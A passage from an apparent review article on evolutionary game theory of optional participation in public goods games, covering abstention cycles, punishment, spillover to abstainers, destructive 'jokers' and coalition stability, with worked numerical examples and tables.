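The closed loops depend sensitively on the copying rule. If people always copy anyone they meet who has a higher payoff, however small the difference, simulated populations settle into a regular oscillation. If they instead choose the best response to what everyone is doing, the oscillations die down and all three strategies coexist. In both cases some people keep contributing.

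In Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, two populations play the game together, but people copy only members of their own population. The shares of each strategy can then settle, provided that neither population starts dominated by a single strategy. This steadies contributions without raising them, because the overall shares settle at the original equilibrium.

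Replicator dynamics assumes an infinite population, in which a rare strategy never quite disappears. In a finite population, especially a small one, a strategy can die out by chance at the low point of its cycle, and if abstainers die out first, nothing stops free riders from taking over. Stock, Valverde and colleagues (2024), in *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups*, simulated 8,192 people with σ = 1 who sometimes copied the wrong person. When r was 2 or less, everyone ended up abstaining. When r was at least as large as the group, so that contributing was worthwhile even in a full group, everyone ended up contributing. Between these values, the strategies often cycled, but the cycling could be temporary. In three runs with 10,000 people, groups of five and r = 3.5, the population swung widely between the strategies until only free riders remained. A lost strategy cannot return in these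 simulations, so they probably overstate how permanent such outcomes are.

Where people interact only with their neighbours, exit helps in another way. Hauert and colleagues placed players on a square grid, set σ = 1, and had players tend to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. Without exit, contributors survived only by clustering, and only if r was above about 3.9. With exit, they survived whenever r was above 2, because abstainers slowed the spread of free riders and left space for clusters of contributors to expand. At low values of r, however, the average payoff fell below σ, so the population would have been better off with no project.

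### Punishers who need a way out

Contributing collapses in every cycle once contributors are common. Fining free riders could prevent this, but fining is costly, so contributors who leave it to others earn more than those who do it. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) asked how people who fine could become common. They credit James Fowler (2005) with the idea that the option to stay out could help, but object that in his model a single contributor can run the project.

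Hauert and colleagues model a population of 100 with the same N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1. A punisher contributes 1 like other contributors, then pays 0.3 to fine each free rider in the group, who loses 1 for every punisher present. People tend to copy those who earn more and very rarely try a strategy at random. Hauert and colleagues calculated the share of time the population spends in each state, assuming that these random trials are so rare that nearly everyone is using the same strategy when the next one occurs.

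| Rules | Punishers | Contributors who do not punish | Free riders | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit, no punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Exit and punishment | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Punishment, no exit | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Exit, and punishers also fine abstainers | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

If contributors and punishers earn a net payoff of 2, abstainers 1 and free riders 0, the average payoff is about 1.8 when both abstention and punishment are possible, 1.3 with abstention alone and 0 with punishment alone. The average with abstention alone exceeds the abstainers' payoff of 1, so the rule that nobody does better than an abstainer in the long run holds under replicator dynamics but not in every model of copying.

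When players cannot opt out, punishers fail to spread because the first one does worse than most free riders. A single punisher in a group with four free riders contributes 1, gets back 0.6 and spends 1.2 on fining the others, for a net payoff of −1.6. Most free riders are in other groups and earn 0, so hardly anyone copies the punisher.

The first punisher in a population of abstainers has nobody to fine and does no worse than anyone else. Once a second punisher appears, the two each earn a net 2 whenever they meet. Hauert and colleagues estimate that a single punisher has about a 25 per cent chance of taking over a population of abstainers, the same as an ordinary contributor, compared with 1 per cent for a newcomer with no advantage.

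Established punishers are hard to displace. A free rider in a group with four of them gets 2.4 from the project and pays 4 in fines, for a net payoff of −1.6, while each punisher nets 1.1. But as long as nobody free-rides, contributors who do not punish earn exactly what punishers earn, so they can slowly replace punishers by chance. By a formula in Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund's paper, free riders can spread in this example once fewer than 10 per cent of the population punish. Without the option to abstain, nothing then displaces the free riders, and a simulated population that began with only punishers was later overrun. With that option, abstainers displace the free riders, and punishers then have as good a chance as ordinary contributors of displacing the abstainers.

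Two variations in the 2007 paper extend fines beyond free riders. Fining contributors who fail to punish made little difference, because punishers, free riders and non-punishing contributors were seldom present together. Fining abstainers made punishers more secure once they were common, but it cut the first punisher's chance of taking over from 25 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because that punisher had to fine everyone around them. Compulsory participation, which otherwise fails, can work if people try strategies at random often enough. A few free riders are then always present, and contributors who do not punish no longer spread unnoticed.

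An institution can also impose the fines. Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2012), in *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, found that when participation is optional, these fines work at 1/n of the cost required when it is compulsory, where n is the group size.

### Limits on what exit can do

Allowing people to abstain does not always help punishers. Shin, Vallury and colleagues (2022), in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, simulated 128 groups of 20 to 120 members. Everyone who joins starts from an income of 1, contributing costs 0.2, and participants gain up to 0.5, depending on how many in the group contribute. Groups with more contributors also tend to take over other groups. In groups of 80 or more, the option to abstain raised contributions only when abstainers' side income was between about 0.8 and 1.0, and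 it worked best at 0.95. At 1.05, contributions fell far below their level under compulsory participation. In groups of 60 or fewer, the option did not raise contributions at any side income.

These numbers do not apply to the game of Hauert and colleagues. In the simulations, the benefit depends on the proportion of contributors in the whole group, abstainers included, so a contribution returns no more to those who remain when others leave, which removes the mechanism behind the abstention cycle. A side income of 0.95 is also less than the 1 that free riders earn when nobody punishes them, so the only free riders it attracts are those who face fines. Shin and colleagues do show that exit can draw away punishers as well as free riders, and that its effect then depends on the side income and the size of the group.

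A more basic objection to the 2007 model is that only contributors can punish, and they fine the people who exploit them. *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) lets everybody punish anybody. Each player contributes, free-rides or abstains, and separately decides whether to punish contributors, free riders and abstainers, which makes 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak calculated the outcome for 100,000 random combinations of r, σ, fines and costs, in groups of five. Players contributed 34 per cent of the time without punishment and 87 per cent of the time when only contributors could punish free riders. With all 24 strategies available, contributions fell back to 34 per cent.

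The three most common strategies in the full set each punish the one type that would otherwise displace them. Contributors who punish free riders made up 21 per cent, free riders who punish abstainers 20 per cent, and abstainers who punish contributors 22 per cent. Abstainers who punish contributors stop contributors from displacing them, the step on which the whole cycle depends. With the numbers from the 2007 model, two contributors in a group with three such abstainers each net 2 from their project and lose 3 in fines. The abstainers spend 0.6 each on punishing and keep 0.4. They gain nothing by punishing, but the contributors end up with less than they do, so nobody copies the contributors.

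García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, found that contributing can prevail again if free riders may punish contributors but abstainers may not. The dispute is therefore about whether someone who stays out of a project can still harm those who join it. Rand and Nowak admit that it may seem strange for people who avoid a joint project to seek out and punish its contributors, but they see no reason to assume in advance that only contributors punish. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, agree that modellers should include every strategy of the same complexity instead of choosing a few by hand, and add that the assumptions should fit observed behaviour. For example, a hare hunter who has gone to another valley cannot punish the stag hunters, but a farmer who keeps out of a shared irrigation scheme can punish its members if he lives among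 them.

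## Theory of optional participation when the benefit is undivided or reaches abstainers

In the abstention cycle, free riders displace contributors, abstainers displace free riders, and contributors displace abstainers. Free riders gain on contributors in almost any public goods game, but the other two steps need special conditions. In a commentary on Hauert and colleagues' 2007 model of punishers, the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew welcomed it as the first cogent account of how punishment could get started. They argued, however, that it covers only collective action in which the group can keep abstainers from using the good, abstaining yields more than joining a group in which everybody free-rides, and there are no economies of scale, so that two contributors do as well per head as twenty.

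### Cattle raids, hunts and whales

Boyd and Mathew illustrate excludability with two kinds of fighting. Warriors who raid a neighbouring people for cattle keep the cows, and those who stay at home get nothing. Warriors who drive off an invading army protect the land, homes and lives of the whole village, including anyone who hid during the battle. A villager who avoids that battle still benefits, so nobody can abstain in the sense the model requires. Some of the modellers later conceded that "public goods game" is a misleading name for a game with abstainers, because public goods are non-excludable by definition, and called it a "joint effort game" instead. Hauert and colleagues had already cited the climate as a case where nobody can opt out, and they expected widespread free-riding there.

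Whether people do better by abstaining than by free-riding together depends on what free riders give up. Some hunters eat small kills in the bush before returning to camp. To get a share, a person has to leave the garden for the day and join the party, and if everyone in the party is lazy, that person would have done better to stay at home. But in many small societies, hunters bring the meat back to camp, where others can scrounge some of it. A free rider can then tend the garden all day and still get some meat.

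Suppose the five people in the running example live in one camp and share every kill, and gardening earns the side income of 1. Someone who gardens and scrounges gets 1 plus 0.6 for each hunter. If nobody hunts, the scrounger gets 1, the same as a gardener who refuses meat. Abstainers no longer have an advantage that could displace the free riders, so the cycle stops. Nobody has a reason to start hunting either, since a lone hunter spends 1 on effort, loses the garden income of 1 and gets back 0.6.

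The usual formula contains an easily missed assumption about scale, that the payoff depends only on the proportion of participants who contribute and not on how many participants there are. Boyd and Mathew think this is roughly right for people who share food as insurance against bad luck. It is wrong for the villagers of Lamalera in Indonesia, who hunt whales together, and for war, irrigation works, forts and roads. It may be wrong even for a cattle raid, whose proceeds the raiders can keep to themselves. Boyd and Mathew consider the cases where the assumption fails to be the important ones, because the ability to mobilise large groups distinguishes human cooperation from that of other mammals.

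Hauert and colleagues' examples of abstaining were collecting mushrooms instead of joining a collective hunt, staying at home instead of joining a raiding party, growing potatoes on one's own plot instead of giving it to a commons that overgrazing will probably ruin, and scattering into the woods instead of building a stronghold. The stronghold is a poor example because two people cannot build one, although those who flee into the woods do forgo its protection.

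In 2009 Mathew and Boyd published a more general model, which allows for economies and diseconomies of scale, for rival and non-rival use, and for free-riding to be either better or worse than abstaining. They concluded that optional participation does not generally favour cooperation and that the earlier result depends on particular assumptions about payoffs.

### An undivided good reserved for those who join

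Take the five players again, with a side income of 1 and a good that the group can keep for its participants, such as a scrambled television channel. At g = 0, free-riding gains 0.4 in a pair just as it does in a full group. If a share z of the population abstains, the average gain from free-riding is

F(z) = 0.4 × (1 − z⁴)

where 1 − z⁴ is the chance that at least one of the other four joins, without which there is no project. This gain is positive whenever anybody else takes part, so under replicator dynamics the ratio of contributors to free riders can only fall. Abstainers then displace the free riders, and the population ends with everybody staying out.

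With a divided good, people who leave raise the return for those who remain. How much congestion does this take? For any g above 0, a contribution returns most in the smallest project, a pair. Contributing is therefore worthwhile in some group only if it is worthwhile in a pair:

0.6 × (5/2)^g > 1, which requires g > ln(1/0.6) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.56

The next table gives the payoffs in a pair and the share of abstainers at which free-riding stops paying on average.

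| Congestion exponent g | Return per contribution in a pair | Net payoff if both contribute | Free-riding stops paying when abstainers exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | never |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.51 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | never |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 89% |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.39 | 65% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 46% |

When a good is just above the threshold, contributors regain the advantage only if almost everybody stays out, and then most invitations produce no project. The threshold of 0.56 is specific to this example. If a contribution returned 0.8 in a full group instead of 0.6, the threshold would be about 0.24. If it returned 0.4, the threshold would be exactly 1, which is the earlier rule that the multiplier r must exceed 2 when participants divide the proceeds. Inviting ten people instead of five, with a return of 0.6 when all ten join, lowers the threshold to about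 0.32, because the group can shrink further.

Contributors also have to displace abstainers, which they cannot do at g = 0. Two contributors net 0.2 each and three net 0.8 each, less than the abstainers' side income of 1, while four net 1.4 each. When most people abstain, groups rarely include four contributors. Even without free riders, contributors would earn more than abstainers on average only once they made up more than half of the population. In effect, an undivided good has economies of scale per head, so the population cannot move out of abstention gradually.

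In the example, both obstacles disappear at the same value of g only because the side income equals the cost of contributing. Each member of a contributing pair nets twice the return on one contribution, minus 1, which exceeds a side income of 1 exactly when the return exceeds 1. With a side income of 0.1, the pair would do better than abstainers even at g = 0, although each member would still gain by free-riding.

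The result depends on which obstacle to contributing is present. A version developed after the 2007 paper, by some of the same modellers, keeps only the temptation to free-ride. In this version, which García and Traulsen mention as a variant of the standard game, the proceeds of each contribution go only to the other participants. If r is 3, two contributors give each other 3 and net 2 each, well above the side income. But a participant who holds back saves the full cost of 1, whether in a pair or in a group of five, so contributing is never the better choice, however many people abstain.

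A colleague had called the original result a "sleight of hand" because the dilemma vanishes in small groups. The dilemma remains in this version, where contributors get nothing back from their own contributions. Punishers still came to dominate a finite population when people could abstain, while free riders dominated when they could not. Punishers were even more common than in the original game, because contributors who do not punish find it harder to displace abstainers and so less often take the place that punishers would otherwise fill. In an infinite population without punishers, each burst of contributions still ends with everybody abstaining. In a finite one, people who occasionally try a strategy at random can set off the next burst, as long as two contributors who meet earn more than abstainers do.

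An undivided good therefore does not always stop the cycle. If the side income is 0.1, each strategy in the running example still loses to another at g = 0, and a finite population could keep returning to contributions. If the side income is 1, the population cannot return this way, because a pair of contributors would earn less than the abstainers.

Whaling is harder still, because a few contributors may achieve nothing. *Increasing returns to scale* describes a simpler hunt, in which people surround their prey. If each hunter can cover a length l, n hunters can form a circle of circumference n × l, which encloses an area of l² × n²/(4π). Twice as many hunters enclose four times the area, or twice as much per hunter.

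Suppose that a project in the running example fails with fewer than four contributors, and that with four or more, each contribution returns 0.6 to every participant. If only two or three people try it, each loses 1. A person with three contributing partners nets 1.4 by contributing, 1 by abstaining and 0 by free-riding, because the crew catches no whale without a fourth contributor. A crew of exactly four would therefore keep cooperating without punishment. A fifth member would net 2.4 by free-riding and only 2 by contributing. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* finds more generally that free-riding is not always the best choice when the multiplier depends on the number of contributors. Economies of scale can thus make a project hard to start but easier to keep going. Boyd and Mathew's criticism concerns the difficulty of starting.

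### Abstainers who share the benefit

Now suppose that the group cannot fully exclude abstainers, and that each of them receives a share s of what a participant gets. For a cattle raid s is close to 0, and for village defence it is close to 1. The good is undivided, so abstainers take nothing away from participants. If four others contribute, a fifth person gets:

- 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2 by contributing
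- 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 by joining and free-riding
- 1 + 2.4 × s by abstaining

Abstaining yields more than contributing when s exceeds 1/2.4, or about 0.42, and more than free-riding when s exceeds 1.4/2.4, or about 0.58. Both thresholds fall when there are fewer contributors, because abstainers then give up less.

| Others who contribute | Contribute | Free-ride inside | Abstain | Abstaining beats contributing when s exceeds | Abstaining beats free-riding when s exceeds |
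|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1 + 2.4s | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1 + 1.8s | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 + 1.2s | any value | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 + 0.6s | any value | any value |

When s is above 0.58, staying out is each person's best choice whatever the others do. If everyone stays out, there is no project and each person earns 1, instead of the 2 each would net if all contributed. The project is still at least as worthwhile with spillover. At s = 1, each contribution gives the five people 3 in total and costs the contributor 1 in effort and 1 in lost side income.

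At s = 1, abstaining is a way to free-ride from outside the group, like a villager who works in the fields while the others man the walls. The abstainer collects 3.4, the whole benefit plus the side income, which is 1 more than a free rider inside the group gets. In the game with exclusion, an abstainer, like Rousseau's hare hunter, earns the same whatever the group does, so abstaining is attractive when the project is going badly and unattractive when it is going well. With enough spillover, the abstainer's income rises with every contribution, and staying out can be most tempting when the project is going well.

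It might seem that a divided good would escape this problem, since a smaller group raises the return to each member. But abstainers who still use the good crowd it too. Suppose that two players join, three abstain, and each abstainer takes a share s of a participant's portion. Each contribution yields 3 in total, of which a participant gets

3 / (2 + 3s)

This exceeds the cost of 1 only if s is below one third. At s = 1 it is 0.6, the same as in a full group, even though three people did not join. A fishery works like this when crews that refuse to sign a catch agreement go on fishing. A congestible good therefore supports the abstention cycle only if the group can also keep most of it from those who stay out. This exclusion makes the good in the optional game very different from a common-pool resource.

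The share s measures only the benefit that reaches abstainers. Abstainers may also change the size of the participants' common pool, as in *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation* (2024), where they can add to it or reduce it.

### Punishment as a remedy

These results remove one explanation of how punishment becomes common for undivided goods or goods with spillover, but they don't show that punishment fails for such goods. In a full group of the running example, g makes no difference, so four established punishers reduce a free rider's payoff to −1.6 whether or not the good is congestible. The difficulty is with the first few punishers. At g = 0 and a side income of 1, two punishers who meet among abstainers net 0.2 each, so nobody has a reason to copy them.

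Spillover creates a problem even for established punishers, because fines that fall only on participants can drive people out. A free rider who faces fines can start contributing, for a payoff of 2, or leave, for a payoff of 1 + 2.4s, which is better once s exceeds 0.42. Punishers would then have to fine abstainers too. At s = 1 they would need to take more than 1.4 from each abstainer to make contributing better, which four punishers could easily do with fines of 1 each. But a lone punisher would have to pay to fine everybody else, as in the 2007 variant with fines for abstainers.

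The option to leave might still help a little even if it doesn't raise the return on a contribution, because punishers have fewer people to fine once some free riders leave. But Shin and colleagues point out that it can draw away punishers too.

An institution can take over the cost of fining from individuals. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) compares the same penalties in compulsory and optional games. In a compulsory game, medium-sized penalties leave two stable outcomes, general contribution and general free-riding, and the population's starting point determines which one it reaches. Sasaki found that if people can abstain, the same penalties always lead to contribution in the end.

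The running example shows why. Suppose an institution spends a fixed budget on fines, split among the free riders it finds, and the fines total 1 in a group of five with a divided good. A lone free rider among four contributors gets 2.4, pays the whole fine and nets 1.4, so contributing is better. If all five free-ride, each pays only 0.2, while someone who switched to contributing would net −0.4. General free-riding is therefore also stable, and if nobody can abstain, the institution would have to raise the total above 2 to end it. If people can abstain, free riders leave for the side income of 1, and pairs of contributors then displace the abstainers.

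That last step fails when the good is undivided and the side income is 1. The fines would protect an existing group of contributors but would not create one. When spillover is above 0.42, a person who would otherwise be fined can avoid this by leaving and still do better than a contributor. Cheap penalties therefore work in the optional game partly because abstainers in it get only the side income.

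Boyd et al. (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, propose that punishment can get started without the option to abstain if people punish together. If punishers in the 2007 model acted only when enough others would join them, a lone punisher among four free riders would not punish, and would net −0.4 instead of −1.6.

Another weakness of punishment is that contributors who leave the fining to others gradually replace those who do it. *Increasing returns to scale* addresses this with a model in which the return on contributions grows faster than their number. If it grows steeply enough, punishers dominate and these contributors cannot replace them. Economies of scale block the route from abstention to punishment, but they may help preserve punishment that has become common in another way.

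### Exclusion as a remedy

Exclusion targets the spillover itself, but insiders gain from it directly only if the good is congestible, which affects whether any of them will pay for it. Suppose that two contributors share a project with three free riders. Each contributor nets 0.2, whatever the value of g, since the group is full. If they expel the three and the good is divided, each contributor nets 2. At a cost of 0.3 per expulsion, one of them could pay for all three and still net 1.1. If the good is undivided, the expulsions do not change either contributor's benefit, and the one who paid for them nets −0.7.

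*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* treats expelling free riders from a shared benefit as a form of punishment, alongside fines. Hauert and colleagues likewise suggest that ostracism was probably an early form of severe punishment, and see a smooth transition between choosing not to take part and being shut out. In the running example, abstaining and being expelled lead to the same payoff if an expelled person can go back to earning the side income. That person gets 1 + 2.4s if four contributors carry on. A contributor in a full group nets 2, so the threat of expulsion is effective only while s is below 0.42. Above that, an expelled person earns more than a contributor.

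The freedom to join a group and the power to refuse members can have very different effects on cooperation. In the simulations in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014), players judged one another by reputation before forming a group. Cooperation did not last when anyone could choose to join, but it did when a candidate needed the consent of every member. Nakamaru and Yokoyama credit ostracism, not optional participation, with sustaining cooperation.

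Their remedy requires a benefit that members can withhold. A village that defends its walls cannot leave a shirker's house in the middle undefended. It can still refuse the shirker something else, such as a share of the harvest or help with a roof, but somebody then has to bear the burden of refusing.

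## Theory of abstainers who raise or lower what participants share

Abstainers can affect the group, in addition to receiving the benefits described in the previous section. *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation*, by Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto, gives the example of two villages that share a bridge, where some villagers cross the river in their own boats instead. The boat owners may still help maintain the bridge, or they may damage it.

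### Adding the abstainers' effect to the payoffs

Khatun and her coauthors extend the optional game by letting each abstainer add a fixed amount β to the pool that participants divide, or take it away if β is negative. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, use the same formula and add punishers. If N people receive an invitation, S of them join and n of those contribute 1 each, the payoffs are:

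- free rider: (r × n + β × (N − S)) / S
- contributor: the same amount minus 1
- abstainer: σ

In the running example with a divided good (r = 3), if three people contribute and two abstain, each contributor nets 2 when the abstainers have no effect, 2.33 when each abstainer adds 0.5 to the total that contributors share, and 1.67 when each takes away 0.5. In both papers, abstainers get the side income σ and none of the group's benefit, so neither paper covers a villager who stays at home during a battle and still enjoys the peace.

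Song and colleagues' example of a positive effect is patients who switch to private doctors and so relieve crowding in the public health service. But dividing the pool by S already accounts for the smaller number of users, so a positive β has to represent something more, such as the taxes that private patients still pay. Their example of a negative effect is an expert who leaves a knowledge-sharing group and takes away expertise that the others relied on.

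The abstainers' effect is the same for contributors and free riders, so in the running example free riding still loses its advantage over contributing once about 46 per cent of the population abstains. β instead changes how attractive it is to join.

### Which combinations keep contributions alive

Khatun and colleagues worked out the long-run result under replicator dynamics for groups of five with r = 3, varying σ and β each between −1 and 1. In their model, people very rarely try a strategy at random.

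| Side income σ | Abstainers' impact β | Where the population ends |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Zero | Endless cycle of all three strategies |
| Positive | Positive, but smaller than σ | Steady mix of all three strategies |
| Positive | Positive and larger than σ | Free riders and abstainers, no contributors |
| Positive or zero | Negative | Everyone abstains |
| Negative | Negative | Everyone abstains or everyone free-rides, depending on the start |
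| Negative | Positive | Everyone free-rides |

Contributions persist only if abstaining gives a positive payoff and does not harm the group. They are highest when σ is close to 1 and β is close to 0, so help from abstainers reduces them.

This is because free riders can survive on what abstainers put in. Without contributors, free riders and abstainers settle into a mix in which the abstainers' share is σ/(σ + β). If σ is 0.8 and β is 0.7, 53 per cent abstain, which is above the turning point of 46 per cent, so groups are small enough for contributors to return. If σ is 0.4 and β is 0.9, only 31 per cent abstain and contributors cannot return. Khatun and her coauthors give the condition for contributors to return as σ greater than β, but the exact turning point requires only that σ exceed about 0.86 × β.

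Even when contributors survive, a larger β leaves fewer of them. At the balance point, contributors, free riders and abstainers all earn σ. The more abstainers add to the pool, the fewer contributors are needed for participants to earn σ, and free riders replace them. With σ = 1, contributors make up 27 per cent of the population when β is 0, 15 per cent when β is 0.5 and 4 per cent when β is 1. Since everyone still earns σ, what the abstainers add leaves nobody better off.

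Khatun and colleagues also let people try a random strategy about one time in a hundred. Contributions then survived over a slightly wider range of parameter values, including some cases of mild harm, such as σ = 0.8 with β = −0.05, but never when abstaining had a negative payoff.

### Punishers who depend on the abstainers

Song and colleagues started from the 2007 model of punishers, with the same group size, fines and costs. They also measured how much of the time the whole population uses each strategy, and they count punishers as dominant if everyone is a punisher more than half the time.

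With a side income of 1, the value of r that punishers need depends on what the abstainers do to the pool.

| Impact of each abstainer (σ = 1) | r needed for punishers to dominate | Punishers' share of time at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | about 1.4 | 88% |
| 0 | about 2 | 86% |
| −1 | above 3 | 13% |

In the last case, the population spends 85 per cent of its time with everyone abstaining.

Most of this follows from a comparison between contributors and abstainers. In a group of two, three, four or five contributors, each nets r − 1 plus a share of whatever the abstainers add, which is 1.5 × β in a pair and nothing in a full group. The average share over the four sizes is about 0.6 × β. Contributors do better than abstainers on this average if

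r − 1 + 0.6 × β > σ

With σ = 1, the required r is 2 for β = 0 and 1.4 for β = 1, as in the table. For β = −1 the formula gives 2.6, which is too low because the average doesn't reflect how hard it is for contribution to get started. At r = 3, two contributors facing three harmful abstainers net 0.5 each, half of what the abstainers earn, while three contributors net 1.33 each. The first few contributors therefore do worse than abstainers and usually disappear before groups of three become common.

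When the side income drops to 0.5 and r stays at 3, helpful abstainers no longer benefit punishers. Punishers hold the population 86 per cent of the time if β is 0, but free riders hold it 100 per cent of the time if β is 1.

The table shows what free riders collect from the abstainers when β is 1 and nobody contributes.

| Free riders in the group | Abstainers | Each free rider gets | Beats a side income of 1? | Beats a side income of 0.5? |
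|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | No | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

The average of the four payoffs is 0.6, so abstainers who earn 1 can still displace free riders, but those who earn 0.5 cannot. Nothing else then removes the free riders, since a lone punisher among them loses heavily. Song and colleagues found that with β = 1, punishers dominate only if the side income is above 0.6. The model without punishers also required the abstainers' income to be large compared with their gifts.

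They conclude, paradoxically, that if private patients ease the burden on public health care, the people who keep up its standards by sanctioning others need private care to be attractive. However, the model is much simpler than a real health service, since it treats all abstainers as identical and has people meet at random.

Harmful abstainers have the opposite effect when the side income is low. With σ = 0.5 and β = −1, punishers still dominate at r = 3, although a newcomer who contributes has only a 5 per cent chance of taking over a population of abstainers, compared with 16 per cent when abstainers do no harm. Punishers can also survive when abstaining brings a loss, down to a σ of about −0.3. Free riders who share a group with harmful abstainers lose more than that, so people still choose to abstain. This is a narrow exception, since a negative side income nearly always led to free-riding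 in 10,000 calculations with randomly chosen values.

### Jokers, who destroy and gain nothing

*The Joker effect* (Arenas, Camacho and colleagues, 2011) had already shown that abstainers who do harm can help cooperation. Its jokers take no part in the project, earn nothing and each do damage d, which the participants share. In the terms used above, σ is 0 and β is −d.

Jokers displace free riders because the damage they do leaves free riders with less than the 0 that jokers get. In a group of four free riders and one joker, with r = 3 and d = 0.4, each free rider loses 0.1. Once everyone is a joker, a single contributor can start the recovery. In a group with four jokers, that person contributes 1, receives the full 3 and loses 1.6 to the jokers' damage, for a net payoff of 0.4. Contributors therefore spread, free riders follow them, and the cycle begins again.

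The condition for this cycle is

r > 1 + (N − 1) × d

In the example, contributions survive only if the damage d is below 0.5. At d = 0.6 the lone contributor would lose 0.4, and everyone ends up as a joker. The damage also has to be above zero. A harmless abstainer with no side income earns 0, the same as a free rider among free riders, and so cannot displace them. Arenas and colleagues found that contributions then die out.

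Cycles with jokers withstand random changes of strategy better than cycles with abstainers who earn a side income. In the standard optional game, where abstainers earn that income, occasional random changes turn the closed loops into a steady mix of strategies. With jokers, rare random changes produce a cycle of fixed size that the population returns to after a disturbance. The population settles into a steady mix only when the changes are more frequent, typically above about 1 per cent.

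*Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (Requejo, Camacho and colleagues, 2012) found the cycle in simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 people under three rules for copying. When people always copied someone who earned more, and random changes were very rare, the population spent a third of its time in each state. Contributors netted 2 and everyone else earned 0, so the average payoff was about 0.67, compared with 0 when nobody could abstain. Under a rule that sometimes let people copy low earners, contributors dominated for almost half the time at best. With frequent random changes, free riders dominated under all three rules.

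*Constructive agents nullify the ability of destructive agents to foster cooperation* (2024) covers both jokers, who abstain and harm participants, and abstainers who give up some of their own payoff to benefit participants. On their own, the helpful abstainers do not change the dynamics. When jokers are also present, the helpful abstainers keep the damage from promoting cooperation, unless the damage outweighs the help.

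### The contributor who turns up alone

The joker models and the table of signs give different results for harmful abstainers with no side income. Contributions keep coming back in the joker models, while everyone abstains in the table. Khatun and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that a project have more than one participant. This explanation is nearly right, but the requirement alone would not produce the difference.

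When almost everybody abstains, almost every contributor who accepts an invitation finds no other participants. Whether contributions can restart depends on what happens to this lone contributor. The table gives the payoffs for r = 3, σ = 0 and β = −0.4, when an abstainer earns 0.

| What happens to a lone contributor | Where the rule applies | Payoff alone | Payoff in a pair of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
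| Runs the project alone and bears all the damage | Joker models | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Counts as an abstainer | Hauert and colleagues; Song and colleagues | 0 | 1.4 |
| Gets the side income but bears all the damage | The averaged payoffs in Khatun and colleagues | −1.6 | 1.4 |

Hauert and colleagues introduced the rule in the middle row. Khatun and her coauthors state it too, but when they average over group sizes, their formula also subtracts the harm done by the four abstainers from a lone participant's payoff. That person bears all of the damage without having a project, so any harm, however slight, keeps a rare contributor from spreading.

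Under the rule as they state it, a lone contributor loses nothing and a pair nets 1.4, so contributors could spread among abstainers, though slowly at first. Topaz (2025), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, points out that under this rule the growth rate of a rare contributor among abstainers is zero instead of positive, because growth comes only when two contributors happen to meet. The rule still makes the recovery possible at levels of damage that would end the joker cycle, because nobody has to face four jokers alone.

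The rule for a lone participant's payoff also accounts for much of the conflict between the two main papers. With σ = 0.5 and β = −0.8, the averaged formula gives a lone contributor −2.7, and the population ends with everyone abstaining. Song and colleagues give that person 0.5, and a pair nets 0.8 each, so contributors and punishers can return. They also model a finite population with punishers, while the other paper models an infinite population without them. The results for helpful abstainers depend less on the rule. If a lone participant gets only the side income, contributors can return once σ exceeds about 0.67 × β, instead of 0.86 × β.

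The right rule for a lone participant depends on the project. A villager who goes to repair a bridge, finds nobody else there and goes home loses little, whatever the vandals do. A farmer who has already planted beside a shared canal suffers if others break its banks, even if no other member is left. Some projects, such as a small vegetable plot, are worth doing alone.

The outcome also depends on whom abstainers harm. Jokers damage the whole pool, so they hurt contributors and also free riders, who have no other source of income. Topaz models abstainers who harm only contributors. In his model of the erosion of democracy, a third group neither breaks democratic norms nor defends them, but penalises those who confront the norm-breakers. By assumption, this group does better than the defenders even when there are no norm-breakers, because it avoids the constant burden of defence. Defenders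 can beat norm-breakers one against one and still fail to win for good, because the third group displaces the defenders and norm-breakers then displace the third group. In Rand and Nowak's model, abstainers who punish contributors block the return of contributions in the same way.

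## Theory of coalitions and communities whose good reaches non-members

People in the evolutionary models copy whoever earns more, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty is more likely to work out what would happen without its signature. Economists study such decisions by supposing that some players agree to contribute together as a coalition while everyone else acts alone, and then asking which coalitions would last. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) gives the usual test. A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining.

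### How spillover limits a coalition

Take the five players again, with no side income and an undivided good that returns 0.6 per contribution. Only members contribute.

| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets if the good reaches everyone | Each outsider gets if the members can exclude them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – | – |

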